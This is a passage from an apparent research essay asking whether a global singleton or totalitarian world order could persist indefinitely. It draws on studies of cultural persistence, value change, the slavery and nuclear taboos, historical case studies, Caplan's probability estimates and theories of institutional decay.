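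Voth (2020) defends the field in *Persistence*. He questions the validity of the critiques published by then and concludes that persistence is real, though he accepts that researchers can attribute effects to the wrong cause or search through many variables until one gives a significant result. He distinguishes studies that compare like with like, such as old hatred with new hatred, from those that connect very different things, and he has doubts about some of the latter. For example, one study found that a region's technology in 1000 BCE predicts its income today, although early technology was a poor predictor of technology at the time of Christ or in 1500. It is hard to see how an influence could disappear for two thousand years and then return.

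The two sides now agree on more than they did. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026), Voth and two colleagues published software that detects and corrects for the problem Müller and Watson described. They thereby accept that the problem can occur, but not that it explains any particular result. Conley and Kelly say that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

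Their re-analysis also doesn't cover some of the evidence. For the German towns, it tests the Nazi vote but not the pogroms of the 1920s. Voigtländer and Voth had also compared each town with its two nearest neighbours in the sample, typically about 20 miles away, and attacks in the 1920s were still about eight percentage points more common in the towns with medieval pogroms. A north–south trend can hardly explain a difference between towns that close together, although the comparison may still overstate the number of independent cases. Some objections don't apply to the results for immigrants' children either, but countries that shared a history of plough farming often shared a religion and a legal tradition as well. The case for centuries of persistence is therefore reasonably good for German antisemitism and weaker for the plough, and the size of the effect is uncertain in both cases.

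### Stable environments and tradition

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, test an explanation from evolutionary anthropology for why some traditions last and others fade. When people live in much the same environment as their grandparents did, the customs they inherit probably still work, and copying them takes less effort than working everything out again. If the environment keeps changing, inherited customs become a poor guide, and people who judge for themselves do better. Societies whose environment was stable in the past should therefore value tradition more and change more slowly.

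Giuliano and Nunn measured stability by how much the climate varied from one generation of a group's ancestors to the next. They found that groups whose ancestors lived through a more variable climate now care less about maintaining traditions and customs. The pattern appeared both between countries and between ethnic groups within the same country.

The finding has not held up well in later analyses. Its p-value is 0.07 in Conley and Kelly's re-analysis of 72 countries. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the original article's description of its individual-level analysis with the computer code behind it and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction dealt with some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues changed the code to match the text, they found a "more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.

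If the theory is right, traditions under a singleton might last far longer than any in recorded history once it reached technological maturity, the point at which essentially all important technologies have been invented. New technology is probably now the main reason why people's lives differ from their grandparents'. Without it, each generation could find that its inherited customs still worked. No past society has had such stable conditions for long, because each has had to adapt to new tools, crops, diseases or neighbours.

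This possibility would not by itself make an order permanent. Giuliano and Nunn measured how much people say they value tradition, but a population could value its customs and still slowly change them. A stable environment would also preserve the customs that suit it, which might not be the ones the founders chose. Stability also does not prevent what Hanson calls cultural drift, in which norms change at random and there are no rival cultures to weed out bad ones. Finally, a singleton that formed before technological maturity would first have to survive a period of rapid invention, when, according to the same theory, attachment to tradition should be weakest.

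### Values that changed within a lifetime

Surveys can directly measure how many people hold a belief, but only for recent decades. The share can differ greatly between countries. In the World Values Survey of 1999–2004, as Alesina and colleagues report, 3.6% of respondents in Iceland agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, compared with 99.6% in Egypt. Change over time can be almost as large. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Voth lists homosexuality, corporal punishment, smoking, women's work and premarital sex as subjects on which attitudes changed radically in about forty years.

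Europe's history shows how a very old norm can weaken quickly. Europeans have used the plough for thousands of years. According to Boserup's theory, this should have left them with especially unequal views of women's work. Yet Alesina and colleagues rank Europe and its overseas offshoots above the world average for equality, though not among the most equal societies, and note progress in the second half of the twentieth century. If the plough did shape European views for millennia, much of its influence may have disappeared within two or three generations.

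Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries, collected in seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. On the whole, values diverged between countries. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. However, countries close to one another became more similar.

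These results count against Bostrom's idea that a convergence of values could produce a singleton. The trend covers only forty years and could reverse. But those years included the end of the Cold War, the spread of the internet and a great expansion of trade, all of which one might have expected to bring values together. A singleton uniting today's countries would begin with deep disagreements among its citizens, and could not rely on contact alone to remove them.

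### Slavery and the nuclear taboo

Surveys go back less than a century, but laws and events allow a longer comparison. Slavery was legal and widely accepted in many societies for most of recorded history. The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BCE, prescribed death for anyone who hid a runaway slave. Slavery depended on organised force as well as belief. Courts treated people as property, patrols hunted those who escaped, and an American law of 1850 allowed officials to order citizens of free states to help catch them.

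Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, followed by the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. Slavery had existed for at least 3,500 years, and it lost its legal standing everywhere in about two centuries.

Slavery's great age was a poor guide to its future. By a common rule of thumb, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting *t* more. A forecaster who applied this rule in 1750 would have given legal slavery a 94% chance of surviving somewhere beyond 1981, the year the last country abolished it. This one failure does not discredit the rule, since events with a 6% chance do happen. But the rule does not account for mass politics, religious campaigns or industrial economies, which were all new in their modern form.

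The taboo against slavery is stronger in law than in behaviour. Slavery has been legally abolished everywhere, but the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Governments have also used forced labour on a huge scale, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did long after most of the world had condemned slavery.

Foreign pressure did much to spread abolition. The British navy seized slave ships in the Atlantic for decades, and in 1850 it began seizing them inside Brazilian harbours. Brazil outlawed the import of slaves the same year. A singleton that practised slavery would face no foreign navy, so reform would have to come from within. In the United States, internal reform took a civil war, and the side defending slavery might have won if it had held a singleton's overwhelming advantage in force.

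The taboo against using nuclear weapons is far younger, but no state has used one in war since August 1945. No court or police force upholds the taboo, and fear of retaliation explains only part of this restraint. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, even though their opponents had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributes much of the restraint to a growing belief that using such weapons would be wrong. That belief is hard to separate from practical motives, such as the weapons' limited value against guerrillas or the fear that other states would follow the example.

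Researchers judge the strength of the nuclear taboo in two main ways, and both give cause for doubt. The first is to count the years without nuclear use. By the usual statistical standard, about 81 years without a failure are consistent with a yearly chance of failure as high as 3.7%, which would give the taboo an even chance of ending within 19 years. The second is to survey the public. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described to Americans an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save about 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. Leaders may be more cautious than the public, but public revulsion does not seem to be a dependable barrier to nuclear use.

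A singleton would lose part of what upholds the nuclear taboo. Nuclear powers restrain themselves partly because their rivals could strike back or copy them. A world government facing a rebellion would have no such rivals to fear, so its restraint would depend much more on what its own leaders and officials believed.

### Which traits enter the record

Researchers tend to start with a present-day difference and look for its origin, or with a striking historical event that seems likely to have had lasting effects. Few would look for the modern effects of a forgotten medieval custom. Journal editors may also prefer evidence of a surprising connection across six centuries to a report that nothing survived. This survivorship bias makes past beliefs and customs look more durable than they were, just as states look more durable when historical databases omit short-lived ones.

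Some researchers, however, have looked for persistence and failed to find it. Voth describes a study of people in Central Africa whose ancestors lived under the Kuba kingdom, a precolonial state. They were no more honest than people from other areas, although long experience of a strong state might have taught them to follow rules. A few such failures are not enough to estimate what share of all beliefs survives for centuries. In *Historical Persistence*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen say the main open question in the field is under what conditions persistence occurs.

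If persistence depends on conditions, a sufficiently powerful order might be able to create them, which would count against the claim that every coordination technology *inevitably* wanes. The German evidence suggests that attitudes last longer in small communities with few newcomers, and a world government could restrict movement, though probably at a high economic cost. It might not need to, because migration seems to have weakened the old hatreds by bringing in people who had grown up with different attitudes. If every region taught the same values, people could move freely without bringing new ones. That uniformity would be hard to achieve, given how far values now differ, and it would leave no cultural boundaries to slow a change that began anywhere inside the order.

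No study has shown that any belief or taboo is permanent, and the historical record is too short to show this, as it is for states. A value with a 7 in 10 million chance of disappearing each year would still have a 99.7% chance of lasting through all five thousand years of written history.

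## Case histories of institutions and regimes built to last

Lifespan data rarely record why a state ended, and studies of old beliefs seldom cover the institutions that taught them. Histories of individual institutions can fill some of these gaps. The founders or rulers of the Catholic Church, the Chinese imperial system, Tokugawa Japan and the communist regimes of the Soviet Union and China all meant their orders to last. Each order kept some features for generations and lost others. The relevance of these cases to a singleton depends on whether the causes of those losses would still exist in a world without rival powers. Rivals contributed to the losses in every case but were seldom the only cause.

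### The Catholic Church

By the Church's count, Leo XIV, elected in 2025, is the 267th pope. The earliest names on the list are uncertain, since Rome may not have had a single bishop until the middle of the second century, but the office is at least 1,800 years old. It survived a vacancy of nearly three years from 1268 to 1271, and a schism from 1378 to 1417 in which two and eventually three men claimed to be pope. Popes have no lawful heirs and usually take office late in life, so the Church has had to become good at succession. Cardinals have elected the pope since 1059, and since 1274 Church law has generally required them to stay locked in until they agree.

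The Church's teaching has changed more than its offices. Medieval councils condemned usury, which then meant any charge for the loan itself, however small. The Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. Theologians gradually allowed lenders to claim compensation for losses or for profits they had given up. In the 1830s Roman officials told confessors not to trouble Catholics who lent at the legal rate, and the 1917 code of canon law permitted lawful interest. Defenders of continuity say the principle stayed the same while the economy changed, because a modern lender gives up a real chance of profit. Even so, Catholic banks now offer contracts that the medieval Church punished.

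The change on religious liberty was faster. In 1864 Pius IX condemned as an error the claim that everyone is free to profess whatever religion reason leads them to think true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared, by 2,308 votes to 70, that everyone has a right to religious freedom. The council said its declaration left intact the traditional teaching on people's duties towards the true religion. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre rejected the declaration as a break with tradition and led a movement of dissenters.

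The Church changed its teaching on usury mainly because commerce grew, which could also happen under a singleton. It came to accept religious liberty more because it had rivals. Italy had taken Rome from the pope in 1870, millions of Catholics lived as minorities in other countries, and communist governments were persecuting them. A Church that governed the whole world would have had less reason to defend religious liberty, because its members would not have needed protection from other governments.

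The Reformation began inside the Catholic Church and ended its supremacy over western Christianity. The Council of Constance had the reformer Jan Hus burned at the stake in 1415. A century later, the Holy Roman Emperor outlawed Martin Luther, but Luther survived because the ruler of Saxony, a state within the empire, protected him. A singleton with strong provincial governors might face a similar revolt. Luther also had the printing press. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give its role in the rise of Protestantism as an example of technology changing which ideologies can spread. They expect this source of instability to disappear at technological maturity.

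### Imperial China

The king of Qin took the title of emperor in 221 BCE. His dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the Han dynasty that replaced it kept the title and much of the administration, including counties run by appointed officials. Later dynasties also fell, and their successors repeatedly kept or restored this system. After the Han fell in 220 CE, rival states divided China for most of the next 370 years, until the Sui dynasty reunified it under the same form of rule. Mongol and Manchu conquerors later became emperors too.

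Chinese imperial rule kept returning partly because its doctrine allowed for rebellion. Heaven was supposed to withdraw its mandate from a bad dynasty and give it to a better one, so a successful rebel could claim the throne without challenging the system. A new ruler also needed people who could collect taxes and keep records, and the available officials had all studied the old system's texts.

Much else changed in China while its rulers kept the title of emperor. The first emperor suppressed Confucian books, but the Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official doctrine. Great families dominated high office for centuries before examinations opened it to a wider group. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister and took over its powers.

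Peasant revolts and mutinous generals brought down several dynasties, and a singleton could suffer both. Foreign powers and ideas did much more to end the imperial system. Britain defeated China in 1842, and Japan did so in 1895. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, and the revolutionaries of 1911 wanted a republic modelled on foreign ones. The last emperor abdicated in 1912. When the general Yuan Shikai proclaimed himself emperor in December 1915, opposition forced him to give up the title the following March. Earlier generals had founded dynasties with no better claim, but by 1915 China had a plausible alternative to monarchy.

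How long the Chinese system lasted also depends on how broadly it is described. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing two books on China, called Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward the lowest point of "3000 years of autocracy". On that description, the tradition continued after the monarchy fell.

An order that kept returning in this way would still not be a lasting singleton. A world government that broke up for 370 years would have lost its supremacy, and one of the successor states might develop a form of rule that permanently replaced the old one.

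### Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a government that held back a military technology. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from the Japanese ministry MLIT, Portuguese traders demonstrated matchlock muskets on the island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Guns then played an important role in Japan's civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, ended the wars, limited travel and trade, and tightly restricted the manufacture and ownership of weapons.

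Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the history of Japan's turn away from guns famous. As Kirkus Reviews summarised it, the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and did not take them up again until an American fleet arrived more than two hundred years later. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a similar account, in which an isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns until the fleet's visit in 1853 gave its government a reason to rearm.

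Specialists think this story is exaggerated. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* draws on Japanese historians to challenge it. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive boar away from their crops, and gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate. According to *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the newsletter writer lupusyonderboy, the government had a standing order in 1673 for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century these numbers were 35 and 250, or about 140 guns a year, a rate at which 10,000 guns would have taken seventy years. Hoya's lecture slides from the University of Tokyo describe a second "introduction" of firearms during the long peace.

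The shoguns controlled guns without abolishing them. With no wars to fight, they could let military technology stagnate for two centuries. The samurai remained a warrior class in name, but most became salaried administrators.

This arrangement broke down after foreign ships arrived in 1853. The shogunate signed treaties that many Japanese found humiliating, and in 1868 the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew it with imported weapons. Both had been on the losing side when the Tokugawa came to power and had been unable to reverse that defeat for 250 years. This suggests that the regime could contain its internal enemies until outsiders weakened it and armed them. But it was also heavily in debt and had suffered serious famines in the 1830s, so it might have fallen later even without foreign ships. It lasted 265 years, slightly less than the average empire.

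A singleton would find it easier to restrict a dangerous technology, since nobody outside could develop it. Its difficulty would be stopping provinces or officials from developing it secretly.

### Communism and Caplan's argument

The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. China's Communist Party has governed for longer, since 1949. But both regimes abandoned much of what their most radical leaders wanted. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union released most of its political prisoners, and Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping dismantled collective farming and brought back markets.

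Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, describes totalitarian governments as attempts to remake human nature by turning people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Most people resist this change, so it requires terror. Caplan adds that only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep power. A ruling party can therefore give up the project and remain in government, as China's did. A singleton that did the same would undergo value drift while keeping its supremacy.

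Caplan then asks whether the short lives of these regimes were inherent or accidental. Foreign armies destroyed some of them, including Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia after four. The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed from the top, when leaders died and their successors had less faith in the system. Caplan attributes this loss of faith largely to the visible success of freer societies.

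In a chapter extracted in *What the Future Holds*, Caplan calls the problem these regimes faced the totalitarian dilemma. A regime that cuts its future leaders off from the outside world falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn about that world, they may stop believing in the system. A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals and no freer society for its officials to envy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Caplan suggested that such a government might last 1,000 or even 10,000 years.

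Some of the history fits this argument well. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978, just before the party adopted his reforms. Alexander Yakovlev, a leading adviser to the Soviet reformer Mikhail Gorbachev, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. But Gorbachev's doubts also had domestic sources, such as shortages and corruption, which were visible without any foreign comparison.

Successors may also soften a regime to protect themselves. By Khrushchev's count, Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934. The survivors had a strong reason to stop the terror, regardless of what they knew about life in the West. Within a month of Stalin's death, they announced an amnesty, proposed by his former secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria, that released more than a million prisoners. Officials in a world state would have the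 same reason to fear a ruler like Stalin.

Caplan himself suggests another cause that does not depend on rivals. He writes in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers". If so, the next generation of leaders will probably be less fanatical simply because they rose to power in a different way. He also calls China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic, which implies that a leader's death does not reliably soften a regime.

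The political scientist Joseph Torigian disputes the usual account of these successions, in which reformers won a debate over policy. Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) is an interview about his book, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. As the book's title indicates, he sees personal standing, intrigue and force as central to the struggles. If he is right, which policies prevailed depended partly on who was better at infighting, and two such contests are weak evidence of a general tendency towards moderation.

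North Korea supports only half of Caplan's argument. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, without ending the system of terror, so a regime can solve the succession problem at least for a time. But the regime has also survived beside a much richer and freer South Korea, which counts against the other half. A neighbour's success is not enough to undo a totalitarian regime that keeps its people isolated.

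### Caplan's probability estimate

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes his estimates under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
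| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The number of countries affects the risk far more in these estimates than genetic screening does. A single world state raises the risk 250-fold compared with keeping the present number of countries. Caplan therefore warns, in Econlib (2008), that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for a world government. His figures also imply that he gives at most a one in five chance of the number of countries falling to one, because at any higher chance the 25% risk under a world state would push his overall estimate above 5%.

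Caplan's 25% already allows for the chance that a world state never becomes totalitarian, so he must think that a totalitarian one would have at least a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its risk of ending is the same every year, that risk must be about 1 in 700 or less. Past empires faced a yearly risk of about 1 in 300, so he is not assuming extraordinary stability. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk about 2,000 times lower than 1 in 700, and Caplan's argument gives no reason to expect that.

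80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25% chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible in the next century, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed. This gives a combined chance of about 0.3%. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, the total would be about 3%, close to Caplan's 5%, though the two estimates cover somewhat different outcomes. Both are informed guesses, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm either one.

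### Would ending ageing solve the succession problem?

Caplan thinks Stalin had worked out how to gain and keep absolute power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling if Stalin's efforts to extend his own life had succeeded.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used data on political leaders to estimate how long authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they did not age. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how far a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of an event at each moment. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that the rulers would gain only about four years on average, on top of roughly twelve.

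If the hazard were constant, a rise in the average reign from 12 to 16 years without ageing would mean that ageing accounts for about a quarter of a ruler's risk of losing power. Most of the remaining risk comes from the people around him. Sandberg found that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most are removed by members of their own circle. The risk is high at first, drops as a new ruler removes his competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. A world dictator would have no foreign enemies but would still face threats from ambitious subordinates.

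Caplan replied that the average dictator is a poor guide to the few who have achieved total control. Stalin, Mao and the first two Kims all ruled until they died of natural causes. The objection is fair, since a singleton would need only one exceptionally secure ruler, but it is hard to test. Observers usually decide that a ruler had total control after he has survived for a long time, so those who lost power early are left out. Ageing may also matter more now than in the past. Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

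Even Caplan's confidence in Stalin would not give a regime a very long life. An 80% chance of ruling for another 65 years, from 1953 to the interview in 2018, corresponds to about a 1 in 290 chance of losing power each year, roughly the same as for an ordinary empire.

Sandberg measured how long rulers stay in power, but regimes often outlive their rulers. *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that a dictator's death in office, unlike most other changes of leadership, seldom leads to a change of regime. The Soviet and Chinese parties also survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but their policies changed greatly. Succession seems to threaten a regime's values more than its existence. A ruler who never died would remove one cause of value drift, though he might still change his mind.

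### What a few chosen cases can show

| Case | What lasted | What changed under the same name | What altered or ended it | Would the cause exist without rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | The papacy and its method of succession | Teaching on usury and religious liberty | Commerce, dissent, the loss of political power | Commerce and dissent would |
| Imperial China | The office of emperor and appointed officials | Official doctrine and the ruling elite | Revolts and invasions, then foreign defeats and a republican model | Revolts would |
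| Tokugawa Japan | The ruling family and control of weapons | The role of the samurai | Foreign ships, then a revolt with imported weapons | Internal enemies would, but without foreign arms |
| Soviet and Maoist communism | Party rule, for 74 years in the Soviet Union and to the present in China | Use of terror, and in China the economic system | Succession, foreign examples, economic failure | Succession and economic failure would |

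A single case can show that a mechanism exists. The history of usury shows that an institution can change its values while keeping its offices, and imperial China shows that a form of rule can return after centuries of division.

Cases like these cannot show how often a mechanism operates. Historians remember the Catholic Church because it survived, and few people study the many ancient cults that left no successor. The communist regimes are famous as ambitious projects that changed course or collapsed. All four cases underwent a major change in doctrine or social purpose. But even if they were a random sample of all long-lived institutions, this result would be consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with as few as 47% of such institutions undergoing a change of that kind.

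The last column of the table is also a judgement about histories that never happened, since nobody can rerun the Soviet Union without the West or Japan without the American fleet. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is weak evidence against future stability because a world government could avoid foreign intervention, and technology might end ageing and the need for human supporters. The cases support the point about foreign intervention more clearly than the rest. A singleton would face no foreign powers, but as long as people ran it, it would still need to choose successors and control its officials.

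## Theories of why institutions decay from within

Rivals contributed to the losses in all four case histories, so those cases don't show what would happen to an institution that nobody attacks. Social scientists have proposed several ways it could decay by itself. Interest groups may accumulate, ruling groups may lose their solidarity or grow too large, and the burdens of complexity may come to outweigh its benefits. Officials may stop caring about their organisation's purpose, rules may become entangled, and norms may drift. In most of these theories the decay starts inside, but outsiders often destroy the weakened institution or frighten its leaders into reform, and a singleton would have no outsiders to do either.

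### Interest groups

The economist Mancur Olson set out the best-known theory in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Suppose an industry receives 1% of a country's income. If it lobbies for a reform that benefits everyone, it pays the full cost of lobbying and gets 1% of the benefit. If it lobbies for a tariff that protects only its products, it gets the whole benefit and bears 1% of the harm. Leaving aside the cost of lobbying, the industry gains from any privilege that costs the country less than a hundred times what the industry receives from it.

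Lobbies take time to form, since each firm would prefer to let the others do the work. Small groups form soonest because their members can see who is not contributing, as Heckelman explains in *Explaining the rain*, a review of 25 years of research on the theory. In a stable country, more and more groups manage to form. They decide slowly because they have to bargain over everything, and many want to keep things as they are. The country becomes slower to adopt new technologies, its regulations become more complex, and its economy grows more slowly.

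Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) illustrates the result with the journalist Ezra Klein's remarks on parklets, small public spaces that replace parking spots. In San Francisco, people raised concerns about fire safety, lost revenue for the transport agency and access for disabled people. Each concern was reasonable, but trying to satisfy all of them led to an outcome nearly everybody disliked.

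The evidence for Olson's theory is mixed. Olson found that older American states had more union members and slower growth. He dated the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War because, he argued, their institutions had been rebuilt afterwards. Heckelman concludes that later studies support the theory on the whole, but few of them directly tested whether interest groups accumulate in stable societies. *Determinants of the Increase in the Number of Interest Groups* (Bischoff, 2003) tested this in 21 developed countries and found that the length of political stability had no significant effect. Interest groups may instead multiply as economies develop. *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (Oates and Wallis) used data on the American states from the whole twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly.

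*The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth* estimates that 10% more regulatory restrictions reduce a typical state's growth rate by about a seventh. It uses differences in the states' ages to isolate the effect of regulation. This method assumes that Olson was right about ageing, so the result is not independent evidence for his theory.

Even if Olson was right, slow growth is much less dangerous for a state without rivals. If a state's economy grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival's, it falls to half its former relative size in about 70 years, and the state may then lose a war. A singleton would only be poorer than it might have been. Interest groups could even make its policies more stable. In *Interest Groups, Democracy, and Policy Volatility*, Heckelman and Wilson (2016) found that interest groups are associated with more stable policy on some measures,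 although this depends on how polarised the society is.

Olson thought that upheavals clear interest groups away. He explained the rapid growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945 partly by the dictatorship, defeat and occupation that had destroyed their old lobbies. No foreign army could do this for a singleton, so its own rulers would have to restrain these groups, and they might have good reason to. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argues that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, whereas one who expects to lose power soon does better by seizing property now. A ruler who takes a third of all income in tax, for example, loses from any privilege that costs the country more than three times what it brings him. A ruler without rivals could be more secure than any in history, but he would still depend on generals, officials and regional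 leaders, who are also interest groups.

### Solidarity and surplus elites

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun, in the *Muqaddimah* of 1377, explained why desert tribes kept conquering richer cities. Hardship and danger make tribe members rely on one another, which gives them *asabiyya*, or group solidarity. This lets them take a city and found a dynasty. Later rulers push aside the kinsmen who might share their power, and they hire soldiers as replacements. Luxury and hired troops are expensive, so taxes rise and trade suffers. By the third generation few people will fight for the dynasty, and another tribe replaces it. Ibn Khaldun put the usual lifespan at three generations of forty years.

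He allowed that a decrepit dynasty can last longer if nobody attacks it, an exception that would cover a singleton. He also observed that Egypt, which had few tribes, was easy to rule without much solidarity. On this theory, a world government would lose its solidarity but could keep its power, unless some group inside the order, such as an army or a persecuted sect, had stayed more united than the rulers.

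Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argued in *Historical Dynamics* (2003) that solidarity grows on frontiers between very different peoples and fades in the safe interior of large empires. A world government would have no external frontier, so his theory suggests that solidarity would fade throughout its territory.

In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov describe a second internal cause of collapse. When the population of an agrarian state grows, land becomes scarce, wages fall and rents rise. Landowners prosper, and their numbers grow faster than the number of offices and estates available to them. If claimants increase by 1% a year and positions by 0.5%, the number of claimants per position doubles in about 140 years. Those who miss out form factions and recruit followers among the poor. Meanwhile, the government runs short of money because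 its costs rise and the elites resist taxes. Civil war eventually reduces both the population and the elites, and growth begins again.

Turchin and Nefedov trace eight such cycles in England, France, Rome and Russia, lasting between about 160 and 335 years. The range is wide, and eight cases chosen by the theory's proponents are not a strong test of it. Scheffer and colleagues found that states became more fragile over their first two centuries, which would fit the theory, but gaps in the historical record may have produced that pattern. In 2010 Turchin predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe up to about 2020. Mass protests followed in America in 2020, and a crowd stormed the Capitol the next January. But the prediction was loose enough that its success could also count in favour of other theories.

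Elite competition could arise without foreign rivals, and a singleton might suffer from it more than other states, since it would contain the most valuable positions in the world and ambitious people could not seek their fortunes elsewhere. But such competition usually leads to a crisis followed by recovery. England remained a kingdom after the Wars of the Roses, and it restored the monarchy eleven years after Parliament executed Charles I.

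Some societies escape the worst of these crises. In *Flattening the Curve*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues propose learning from them. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin cites nineteenth-century Britain, which widened the vote and repealed its grain tariffs, and Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. Outside factors helped both countries. Millions of people left Britain for North America and Australia, and Russia's reforms followed its defeat in the Crimean War. A singleton would have nowhere to send its surplus claimants, at least until it settled space, and no defeat by a foreign power could expose its weakness.

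### The costs of complexity and scale

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that the burden of growing complexity can make a society collapse, even without selfishness or lost loyalty. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, laws and specialised trades, all of which take resources to maintain. They usually start with the solutions that bring the most benefit for the resources used, so each further addition brings less. Eventually a society spends most of its resources on maintaining what it already has. It has little left for an emergency, and some of its regions would be better off on their own.

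Rome is his main example. While the empire was expanding, plunder from new provinces paid for the next campaign. Once expansion stopped, farmers' taxes had to support the empire, and emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus and contained less than 5% silver by about 270 CE. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, until some peasants abandoned their land. However, the eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and survived the western half by nearly a thousand years. Wealth and defensible borders evidently mattered as well.

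Tainter's theory is unusual in implying that a state without rivals is more likely to collapse. He argues that a state with strong neighbours cannot break up into smaller, simpler societies, because a neighbour will take it over. Collapse in his sense happens only in a power vacuum, and a singleton would always be in one. The only obstacle to a region that wanted to leave would be the singleton's own police and army, which would be among the expenses it was struggling to fund.

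He also describes how the Byzantine Empire simplified after losing many of its richest provinces to Arab armies in the seventh century. It settled soldiers on land so that they needed less pay, ran a cheaper administration, and later recovered much of its strength. A large state can therefore reverse the growth of complexity, although the Byzantines did so under the threat of destruction. A new source of energy could also postpone the problem by raising what a society can afford, and cheaper administration could do so by lowering the cost of each new office.

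A world government might also be too large to coordinate. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled an organisation in which each layer of managers carries out only part of what the layer above intended. If every manager supervises ten people and each layer carries out 95% of that intention, an organisation of about a thousand people has three layers below the top and carries out 86% of its leader's intentions. An organisation of about a hundred million has eight layers below the top and carries out 66%.

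Hierarchies lose control as they grow, but slowly, because an organisation has to become ten times larger to need another layer of management. A world administration might need only one more layer than a very large country's. Diversity is probably the greater difficulty, since a larger state has to reconcile more languages, religions and local interests. Hanson thinks existing forms of government become less competent and accountable at larger scales. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he predicts that a world government of any existing type probably would not last long.

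### From shared purpose to private gain

An organisation can also decay while its rules, budget and size stay the same. In *How Institutions Decay*, Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek trace this decay to the motives of the organisation's members. They call an institution strong if people have more than enough motivation to follow its rules, so that they would still comply if compliance became somewhat less attractive. Decay can therefore begin long before anyone breaks a rule, and outsiders may notice it only when this surplus motivation has gone.

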